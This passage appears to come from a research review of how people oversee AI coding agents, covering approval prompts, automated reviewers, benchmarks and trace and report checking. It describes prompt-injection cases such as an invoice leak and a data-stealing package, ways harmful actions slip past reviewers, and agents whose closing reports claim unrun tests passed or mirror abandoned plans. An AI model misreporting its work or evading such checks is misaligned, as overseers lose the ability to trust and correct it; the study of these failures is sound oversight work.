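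People may have had good reasons to change their minds, since a request can look better in context than in the abstract. But an approval prompt doesn't protect someone who answers "never" and then approves the action anyway. That person put too little trust in a fixed rule and perhaps too much in their own judgment. The problem could easily be worse for developers who are tired of prompts, like the Salerno interviewee who called manual approval "exhausting".

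### Self-assessed and tested understanding

All the figures on understanding so far are self-ratings. A few studies have compared such ratings, or people's beliefs, with something the researchers could check.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 Americans for *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The participants imagined training a personal assistant. For a request such as booking a flight, they first picked the data they thought the assistant needed, then chose when it could share various items: always, this time, not this time, or never. The researchers had already determined which data each tool needed, so they could score the answers. In a quarter of the permission questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

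Nobody gave the right permission for every item, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of the items. Sharing too much was considerably more common than sharing too little. What participants believed about the task made a large difference, as the table shows for data that the tools did *not* need:

| What the participant believed | Shared the data | Withheld it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant needs this | 78% | 22% |
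| The assistant doesn't need this | 38% | 62% |

Understanding, which Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, improved decisions, since people who recognised that an item was unnecessary shared it about half as often. But they still shared it more than a third of the time, even though every permission question carried a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect unnecessary data.

The same study also found undertrust. Participants withheld a child's name in 65.1% of the cases where a tool needed it, and passport information in 54.0%. The researchers counted these as errors, but some look like good judgement. A made-up name would sometimes have served as well, and a person may decide that a service isn't worth a passport number. The participants were members of the public handling imaginary data, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to developers.

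For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers interviewed 15 engineers about security and then watched 14 of them complete a programming task with an AI coding tool. Most of the engineers said they didn't fully trust AI with security-sensitive work, and several described treating it as a junior colleague whose work needs checking. But only two of the 14 caught security problems that the task instructions hadn't mentioned, even though the interview should have put security on their minds. One participant, however, said the result was good enough for a study but wouldn't have been at work. Security flaws in code differ from containment failures, but in both cases it matters whether engineers actually follow the careful habits they describe.

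Ratings can also fail to reflect a difference in protection. In Yan's study, the group that set its own rules blocked less overreach than a group that approved every action individually, yet the groups' ratings of their control and understanding didn't differ reliably.

Evidence on beliefs about a particular safeguard is harder to find. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) comes fairly close, though it covers AI chatbots rather than agents that run commands. It reports that users misread a control called "Local-only Processing", which concerns where the system processes their data. Some thought it determined whether the chatbot could look up outside information.

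A search of recent preprints found no study that tests whether developers know where an agent's containment is enforced. One may exist elsewhere, but the main studies of developers' oversight rely on self-reports. The gap is surprising because such a test wouldn't be hard to build. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for code in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They quizzed people on their background knowledge, had them build websites with or without much help from agents, and then asked them questions about the code they had produced.

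A containment version could give developers a configured agent and a list of actions, such as editing a file outside the project with the built-in file tool, or sending data to an unlisted address from a shell command. For each action, developers would say whether it would succeed, what would stop it, and how sure they were. The researchers would then run every action on the same configuration to get the correct answers. Confident wrong answers would show which safeguards developers overtrust or undertrust. The 73.0% who report full understanding might do very well on such a test, but nobody knows yet.

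### Who answers, and what they can report

People can describe their beliefs, worries and reasons, which a log of button presses does not record. They are less reliable on how often they do something, particularly something as forgettable as approving a prompt. They probably understate their carelessness, since hardly anyone has a motive to exaggerate it. The figures of 20.6% who say they approve by default and 33.6% who say they have become less careful are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Salerno and colleagues say this about the second figure. The 47.7% who say they read requests carefully may well be too high.

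The samples also consist of volunteers. Salerno and colleagues recruited unpaid participants through professional contacts, Reddit and other social media, so they may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. It's hard to say how this would bias the results, because enthusiasts might trust agents more than most developers do, while people with a bad experience to report might trust them less.

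Paying respondents creates a different problem by attracting unreliable submissions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues offered six dollars and received 583 submissions, of which they kept 203. They discarded 251 because the respondents had finished implausibly fast, and five because the respondents identified themselves as bots or language models. One answer they removed after checking it manually began "A strong survey response would be:". The screening seems careful, but researchers now have to make sure that AI agents aren't filling in their surveys.

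The figures on how carefully people read permission requests may leave out the people who oversee their agents least. Salerno and colleagues asked respondents whether they had noticed agents requesting permission, and ended the survey for the eight who said no, reducing the sample from 115 to 107. All eight used AI agents in their work. They might have been using bypass mode, an automated reviewer, or a tool that someone else had configured, or they might have been clicking "allow" without registering it.

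## Experiments on approving and refusing single actions

Experiments can measure how often people catch bad requests, which interviews and surveys can't. In three experiments from August and November 2026, researchers planted dangerous or unauthorised requests among an agent's ordinary ones and counted the requests people refused. People caught between 13.6% and 75.8% of the bad requests, depending on the experiment and what they saw.

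### One dangerous command in a routine session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the text on the screen changed.

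The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Claude Code's automated reviewer, which judges actions in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also published how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
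| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both the reviewer and a person had to approve every command, they would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer alone would stop and 76 points more than the person alone.

A second check is most useful when it catches what the first misses. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have refused about 16. The commands that got past the reviewer were apparently harder for people to catch too, perhaps because they looked less alarming.

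The 0.6 points apply to a person who clicks through every prompt in a session. A person might pay more attention to each request if they saw only the few that the reviewer hadn't cleared, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test this.

Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused only about 5%. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. Research on habituation predicts this pattern. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, and they might have missed the command at any point. Unless the researchers placed the command at random, this difference between testers could explain some of the fall. Planting several commands per tester would show more clearly whether each person's refusal rate falls, although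 the first command might put people on guard.

Anthropic sells the reviewer that won this comparison, and it published the result in the post announcing auto mode as the default. The test also used "clearly dangerous" commands, which suit a reviewer that works from written descriptions of dangerous actions. The 89% is hard to judge because the post gives no false-alarm rate for either side. The nearest figure is Anthropic's earlier estimate that the reviewer blocks 0.4% of harmless actions in real use, but that comes from different data.

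As in the laboratory studies of browser warnings, the testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than they would be on their own machines. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Either effect could easily change the 13.6% figure, but they are unlikely to close a gap of 75 points.

### Standing rules that hand the decision back

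People who tire of answering prompts could instead decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, which included sorting email, getting to the airport and wrapping up travel plans. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

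Participants used one of three permission designs. One group of 34 approved or refused each action. For another 44, a model let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the participant. The remaining 35 set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Permission design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
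| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| Model reviews first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

The people with standing rules blocked the least overreach, mainly because 114 of their 140 rules were "ask" rules, which left the decision to a later prompt. Of the group's 245 overreach actions, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and the other 199 led to prompts. Participants approved 133 of those, so 148 overreach actions ran in total.

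That explains how the actions got through, but not why people approved so many more of them than the other groups did. Selection may be part of the reason, since anyone who wrote "never" got no prompt, and the people who did get prompts may have been more permissive. But selection can't explain everything, because even counting all 245 actions, 60% ran, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve or refuse every action. One guess is that people who had chosen "ask" saw the prompt as the system following their instructions and so were less suspicious of the request, though Yan's data can't confirm this.

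Both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping any work the user wanted. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 then let the assistant read their private messages. They couldn't have known in advance that "never" would block only overreach, and keeping the decision open probably seemed prudent.

Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so a team that asked users which permission system made them feel in control would have learned nothing about protection. The standing rules didn't reliably save time, either. Once Yan included the time spent setting them, this group averaged 129 seconds, compared with 142 for those who approved everything.

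The group with the model is relevant to the dispute over automated reviewers. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. If the model had blocked every action it referred, none of the overreach actions would have run, but neither would three actions that the task required, including the ride to the airport.

The sessions were short, about 11 minutes on average, and used an imaginary inbox and imaginary money. "Overreach" also included some actions that many people would welcome. In the group that reviewed every action, 30 of 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and it seems harsh to count that as a failure of oversight. Yan also recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. In the original random sample, that group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group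 that reviewed every action, similar to the adjusted gap of 20 points in the full sample. The gap between standing rules and the model design is less certain, because it wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Four displays of the same request

An approval prompt may leave out what makes an action dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A vendor's note contains a prompt injection, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable. To see the problem, the overseer has to know how the agent built the file and remember the original restriction.

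The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four displays. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. The simplest display was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The last display, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the result of the action. For the invoice request, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. Volunteers had to decide for themselves whether that broke the rule.

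People approved 55.0% of the malicious requests with the conventional prompt, 32.5% with the plain log and 24.2% with the ledger. Most of the improvement came from the added information, since the log alone produced most of the drop. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may well be better than the log, but 20 people per display were too few to establish that. In cases where the danger depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 malicious requests with either display.

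Reading the ledger also slowed decisions, from a median of 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33.2. Fifty ledger prompts would take nearly half an hour, which few developers would put up with. The ledger is more realistic for a handful of important requests a day.

### Sensitivity and bias

With the ledger, people also refused more harmless requests, 14.2% compared with 8.3% for the conventional prompt. They might have become better at recognising danger, or just more willing to refuse. *Signal detection theory* distinguishes these two explanations. It assumes that each request gives the overseer some impression of danger, and that the overseer refuses when the impression is strong enough. Dangerous requests give a stronger impression on average, but some harmless requests look worse than some dangerous ones.

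*Sensitivity* is how far apart the two averages are, and *bias* is where the overseer sets the threshold for refusing. If *c* is the catch rate and *f* the share of harmless requests refused, then

d′ = z(*c*) − z(*f*)

bias = −½ × [z(*c*) + z(*f*)]

where d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the sensitivity. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means the overseer can't distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones at all. A positive bias means that the overseer leans towards approving. The formulas assume that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width.

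With the conventional prompt, people caught 45.0% of the malicious requests, which gives z = −0.126, and refused 8.3% of the harmless ones, which gives z = −1.383. The difference is a d′ of about 1.26. The same calculation for all four displays gives:

| Display | Catch rate | Harmless requests refused | d′ | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
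| Exact details of the call | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People became better at distinguishing the requests and also leaned less towards approving them. The change in bias raised the catch rate more than the change in sensitivity did. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.26 and only the bias had moved to 0.19, people would have caught about 67% of the malicious requests but refused 21% of the harmless ones. If only sensitivity had improved, they would have caught about 55% and refused 5% of the harmless ones. A designer who wants people to stop more attacks without holding up ordinary work therefore needs to improve their sensitivity.

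The rise from 1.26 to 1.77 is also the less certain part. These calculations pool everyone who used a display, and even if every decision were independent, the 95% interval for the rise would run from roughly zero to about one.

### When to ask at all

Reading every prompt carefully takes time, so an agent should ask only when an answer is worth the interruption. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat this as a scheduling problem in *When Should Users Check?*. They first watched eight people use commercial agents. The participants commonly looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

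Checking after every step wastes time on steps that went well, but checking only at the end may reveal an early mistake that forces the agent to repeat nearly everything. Even a fairly reliable agent often goes wrong somewhere in a long task. If each of 12 steps has a 91% chance of success, as in the researchers' image-editing task, the chance that all 12 succeed is 0.91¹², or about 32%.

For each possible next check, the model adds up the expected cost:

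expected time = time to check + P(no error) × remaining time + sum over steps *m* of P(first error at *m*) × (time to find and correct it + time to redo the steps + remaining time)

The calculation of the remaining time assumes the best choice of later checks, so it works backwards from the end of the task. The resulting schedule has more checks where the agent is unreliable or repeating work is slow.

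Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents, once with scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Nearly all the benefit came when the agent made its mistake early, where the checks cut the time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% for mistakes in the middle and slightly increased it for late ones.

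The model is a flawed guide to permission prompts because it counts only time and assumes the agent can fix any mistake by trying again. That assumption works for the wrong item in a shopping cart, but not for deleted photos or a leaked password. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

The model also rests on the assumption that a person who checks will notice an error, but Anthropic's testers mostly didn't. Even in the study of eight users, where the purpose was to find mistakes, they missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. If checks often fail, scheduling more of them brings less benefit than the model predicts and may lower attention at each one.

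### Why catch rates differ so much

The people in these experiments may not have differed much in ability. Their situations certainly did:

| Experiment | Catch rate | Bad requests | What participants were doing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | 13.6% | One per session | Coding |
| Yan, approving every action | 59.6% | 7 of 18 | Supervising an assistant |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 45.0% | 6 of 12 | Judging requests |
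| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 75.8% | 6 of 12 | Judging requests |

*Frequency* is probably a large part of the answer. A person who has just refused two requests expects another bad one, whereas a person who has approved 60 harmless commands doesn't. Nor is this expectation irrational. In signal detection theory, an ideal overseer refuses when the evidence for danger, expressed as a likelihood ratio, is greater than

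[(1 − *d*) / *d*] × [cost of a needless refusal / cost of approving a dangerous request]

where *d* is again the share of requests that are dangerous, and has nothing to do with d′.

If 1% of requests are dangerous and approving one is ten times as bad as refusing a harmless one, an ideal overseer with the sensitivity measured for the conventional prompt would catch only about 12% of the dangerous requests, close to what Anthropic's testers managed. If approving one is 1,000 times as bad, as losing a production database easily might be, the ideal overseer would catch 99% but also refuse about 89% of the harmless requests, making the agent nearly useless. With sensitivity this low, telling overseers to be stricter reduces missed dangers only by increasing needless refusals. They need better information, or a different safeguard has to stop the dangerous actions.

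The experiments also differed in how much *forewarning* they gave. Yan told participants to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", and the opening questions had already described an assistant that reads private messages without being asked. The volunteers in the display experiment knew they were there to approve or refuse requests, and had two practice rounds. Anthropic's testers, much like a developer at work, had no reason to expect a trap.

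The language of the requests also matters. Anyone can see the problem with "Read your private messages", so Yan's participants needed no technical knowledge to object. In a shell command, the problem may be hidden in an option or a file path. Plain language helps only if it includes the relevant fact, though. As the invoice example shows, a request like "Send report.csv to the auditor" can be plain and still leave that fact out.

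The experiments also differed from real use in *ownership of the task*. Real developers have a strong reason to approve an action, because they want the task done, and a strong reason to refuse, because the files are theirs. No participant in the three experiments had both reasons. Anthropic's testers had coding work to finish, so a refusal could hold them up. In the other two experiments, the participants' task was to approve or refuse actions.

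None of the experiments varied these conditions separately, so we can't tell how much each one contributes. Hossain and colleagues suggest varying the frequency of bad requests, which seems the most useful place to start. If people caught, say, 45% of bad requests when half of all requests were bad, but only 15% when one in a hundred was, then frequency would explain much of the disagreement between the studies.

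### The case for an automated reviewer

Unlike a person, a software reviewer doesn't get tired after 50 prompts and isn't trying to finish the task. Anthropic's comparison also suggests that a person adds very little once there is a software reviewer. Replacing a person who approves nearly everything removes almost no protection and saves the time they spent clicking.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. From May to June 2026, it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. The model found a production-level harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary work than the tester experiment, but users chose their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand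 may do so because their work is riskier.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, was one of the outside companies that tested the reviewer for Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the reviewer, and Apollo then tested the reviewer again, including on attacks Apollo had held back. Across both sets of attacks, the share the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

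Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even in bypass mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode's reviewer had almost nothing left to catch. The results for Codex may be more informative about reviewers in general. With a GPT-5.6 model, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.83% with its automated reviewer on, although the sandbox could account for some of the difference. Anthropic commissioned the test and noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of its reviewer.

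### Tests of what the reviewer misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently and got much worse results. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the exact target may not be. For example, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster where other jobs have similar names. The researchers decided in advance which targets the user had authorised, then judged each of the agent's 253 attempts to change something.

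Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions, partly because it doesn't review ordinary file edits inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored data, it often edited the file that listed the data instead, which didn't trigger a review. In total, 51 unauthorised actions got through as file edits.

The reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions it did examine. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, a d′ of about zero, so a block carried essentially no information about whether the user had authorised the action. One plausible reason is that the reviewer never sees tool results, so it may not know whose job has which number. Ji and colleagues suspect that it relies instead on signs such as how many things a command affects.

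The AmPermBench paper also warns against comparing its result directly with Anthropic's estimate that the reviewer misses 17% of overeager actions in real use. AmPermBench deliberately puts authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, whereas most real requests are easier. It covers four kinds of simulated task, with one model and the April 2026 version of auto mode. Anthropic has since given the reviewer more context, such as the state of a Git repository before a command that could discard work. Even so, the 81.0% result shows that the 89% from the tester experiment doesn't hold for the reviewer in general. That figure depends on how clearly the command itself reveals the danger.

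*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolates this problem with pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same request and command, but in one, the script or program that the command runs also destroys a file. As with "make clean", a reviewer that reads only the command can't tell them apart. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks when there was no approval step, and in 62.7% with auto mode.

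On a broader set of 682 tasks, auto mode reduced harm from 19.7% to 14.8%. The researchers used models from companies other than Anthropic for both the agent and auto mode's reviewer, so their results are better evidence about the design than about the product as supplied.

Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated container with no network access. It then gives the reviewer a short report of what happened, such as which files changed and whether the command read a password file. If the reviewer objects, the system restores the container to its earlier state. Caper stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins, a d′ of about 3.3. Without the report, the same reviewer blocked 61.8% of the twins. The report therefore made the reviewer better at telling harmful commands from harmless ones, and did not just change how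 readily it blocked commands. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might write a program that detects the test run and waits until later to do harm.

These failures alone are not a reason to bring the person back. A developer glancing at the same command would see no more than the reviewer does, unless they opened the build file or remembered whose job it was. But developers sometimes do know whose job it is, and the conversation the reviewer reads may not include that information.

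A reviewer that enforces the user's wishes also offers less protection when the user asks for the wrong thing. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, reports that auto mode allowed every tested call that the user's own message requested. That is mostly how an assistant should behave, but an approval prompt gives users another chance to notice their own mistake.

### The remaining 11%

The day after Anthropic published its results, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, pointed out on his blog that the reviewer had let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He accepts that the reviewer does better than people who have to approve actions constantly, but objects that a safeguard that usually works may still not be good enough, particularly against prompt injection, where an attacker can keep trying.

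The arithmetic roughly supports him. If each dangerous attempt has an 89% chance of being blocked, and the attempts are independent, the chance of blocking all of ten attempts is 0.89 to the tenth power, or 31%. Real attempts aren't independent, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. But an attacker who finds wording that gets past the reviewer can use it against many people. Auto mode also lets agents work longer without interruption, so a lower risk per action doesn't guarantee a lower risk per day.

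Willison gives the example of a third-party software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests. The command looks like ordinary preparation, but the program it downloads sends out all the data it can reach. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this. Wu and colleagues found the same weakness, where the harm is in code that the reviewer hasn't read. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

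His preference is compatible with using an automated reviewer. If the agent has only the password to a test database, the reviewer's 11% miss rate matters much less, because the commands it misses can't affect real customers. The reviewer can then handle the many decisions that no fixed limit covers, such as whether a request to tidy up some branches includes a colleague's.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its own experiment suggests that this review would do little good if it came after fifty other prompts in the same afternoon. It would work better as the only prompt the developer sees that day, with the original instruction and the command's actual effects on the screen and half a minute to read them.

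## Experiments on monitoring and reviewing an agent's work

A developer who sees one approval prompt a day doesn't approve the agent's other actions, but can watch it work or check the result afterwards. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly checked afterwards, using rules of thumb such as trusting code that passes its tests. Recent experiments have put people in situations where those rules fail.

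### Code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote one function per task, such as one that totalled the charges on gym members' accounts. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before participants could hand it over. They couldn't see what the checks tested, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

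Each person faced each of three situations twice: the agent's code was correct, it had a *silent defect* that the checks didn't detect, or it had a fault that made the checks fail.

| What the agent wrote | Checks | Faults that people fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct code | Passed | None to fix | Not reported |
| Silent defect | Passed | 28 of 71 (39%) | 4.13 |
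| Visible failure | Failed | No rate reported, but people "readily identified" them | Not reported |

People unsurprisingly noticed the visible failures, since a comment beside the failed checks pointed out the problem. The researchers don't report how often people found fault with correct code, so the 39% can't be compared with a false-alarm rate.

Participants' confidence was almost no guide to whether they had missed a silent defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share of people who fixed the defect ranged from 8% to 75% across the six tasks, while average confidence stayed between 3.83 and 4.50. In the hardest task, the agent's code merged two gym classes if one began exactly when the other ended. Only one of 12 people fixed that defect, and the group's average confidence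 was 4.08.

### Feeling careful and catching the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues divide oversight into three things that a researcher can measure separately:

- *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work. The researchers measured it with ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
- *Behavioural oversight* is what people visibly do to get evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as reading the code, running their own tests or asking questions.
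- *Effective oversight* is whether they find and fix the planted defect.

Surveys of developers mostly measure the first, and logs of ordinary use can measure some of the second. Measuring the third requires someone who knows where the defects are.

The participants weren't idle. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks they did something beyond the required check. The trouble was usually that the extra checking couldn't have exposed the defect:

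| What happened in the 43 tasks where the defect survived | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| The participant ran only the required check | 6 |
| They made generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| They tested a plausible risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| They recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

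In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. Some participants asked the agent itself to check the code, which looks like verification in a log but adds no independent judgement about what could be wrong.

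People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time repairing it. On the tasks where they caught the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), presumably reading or thinking. Counting keystrokes would therefore be a poor way for a harness to measure attention. Participants also wore eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch, but neither gaze nor heart rate reliably distinguished the tasks in which they caught the defect.

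Ratings of *thoroughness* were more useful than ratings of confidence. Sixteen people fixed only one of the two silent defects, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Comparing ratings between people did not help, because people use the scale differently. So people seem to know roughly when they have checked more than usual, but not whether they have checked enough. Asking people whether they looked at this one more carefully than the last is probably better than asking whether they are confident in the result.

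After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, although their average confidence hardly changed. Their checks were better targeted in the second round, but not more frequent. Part of the improvement may be specific to the experimental setting, because one participant said the feedback suggested there "might be a trap in the questions".

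A visible failure may have a similar effect, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the researchers rightly call the result suggestive. If the result holds up, one success undoes most of the caution that a failure produces, and because agents succeed most of the time, that caution would usually fade quickly.

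Programming skill seemed to help here, although the browser studies gave some reason to doubt that technical people make better overseers. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. It makes sense that finding a fault in Python would depend on knowing Python rather than on practice at delegating.

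That is a problem if delegating erodes the skill. In preliminary interviews for the same study, one person said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that overseeing degrades the abilities it requires. Bainbridge made this point about automation long ago, and a single-session experiment can't test it.

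### Reading the agent's trace

Someone who doesn't trust the tests can read the *trace*, the record of steps, explanations and screenshots that many agents display. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser.

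In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes that use tuna, and working out whether an aquarium pass would save money. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 ended with a wrong result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. In the one failed pizza order, the participant believed that the agent had added three items to the cart, according to the trace, when it held only two.

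The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished trace. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked each statement to its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the ranking is only rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one added that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But a step can go wrong even when the sequence is sensible. For example, a flowchart can show that the agent looked up a price without showing that it read the wrong one.

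In the third study, the researchers compared the original display with a redesign that combined the list of requirements with links into the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged four results with each design, and half of the results were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the original display to 77.1% with the redesign, a gain of two correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that this small gain came entirely from participants no longer rejecting correct results, and that they still accepted 11 of the 24 wrong ones.

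Average confidence in those mistaken acceptances did rise, from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. Each average comes from 11 judgements, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the 95% interval only just excludes zero. People also correctly identified wrong results about 40 seconds faster, though that could be chance.

The researchers suspect that the green tick beside each completed requirement contributed to the false confidence. They had made the display follow the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly listed as met still got a tick. Similarly, a tick beside "stayed inside the project folder" would be good evidence if the operating system supplied it, but if the agent did, it would only repeat the agent's claim in a more convincing form.

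This fits Hossain and colleagues' experiment on approval displays, where adding facts had a clearer benefit than rearranging them. Magentic-UI's original trace was long and tiresome, but it already contained most of the evidence.

Reviewing an agent's work does not appear clearly better than approving each action. People fixed 39% of silent defects in the programming study and caught 54% of wrong results in the last trace study, and both figures fall within the range of catch rates for single approvals, from 13.6% to 75.8%. Both may also be too high for ordinary work, because two-thirds of the programming tasks and half of the browsing results contained a fault, and people look harder when faults are common.

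### The agent's closing report

Many overseers read only the message that the agent writes when it finishes, not the code or the trace. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with logs from a public collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, the report referred to 9.4% of the actions. A language model that was given only the report and asked to reconstruct the kinds of action the agent had taken recovered about a fifth of the log.

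A report that listed every action would be useless, so brevity isn't a fault in itself. It is more worrying that when the agent departed from its stated plan, the report tended to resemble the plan more than what the agent had done. The measure is coarse, because four claims don't contain much to compare, but the pattern remained after the researchers allowed for the lengths of the plan, the log and the report. A developer who approves a good plan and later reads a report that matches it may feel they have checked twice. If the report leans towards the plan, the second check adds little, especially when the agent has departed from the plan.

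Some claims had no corresponding action. One report stated that all tests had passed, although the log showed the agent searching through test files and never running them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give no reliable rate for such claims because the model they used to identify them agreed poorly with human judgement.

About 0.3% of the logged actions were commands such as forced pushes and recursive deletions, which are hard or impossible to undo. An overseer would most want the report to mention these commands. Agents may mention them more often than routine file reads, but the study doesn't give a separate figure for them.

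### Watching the agent as it works

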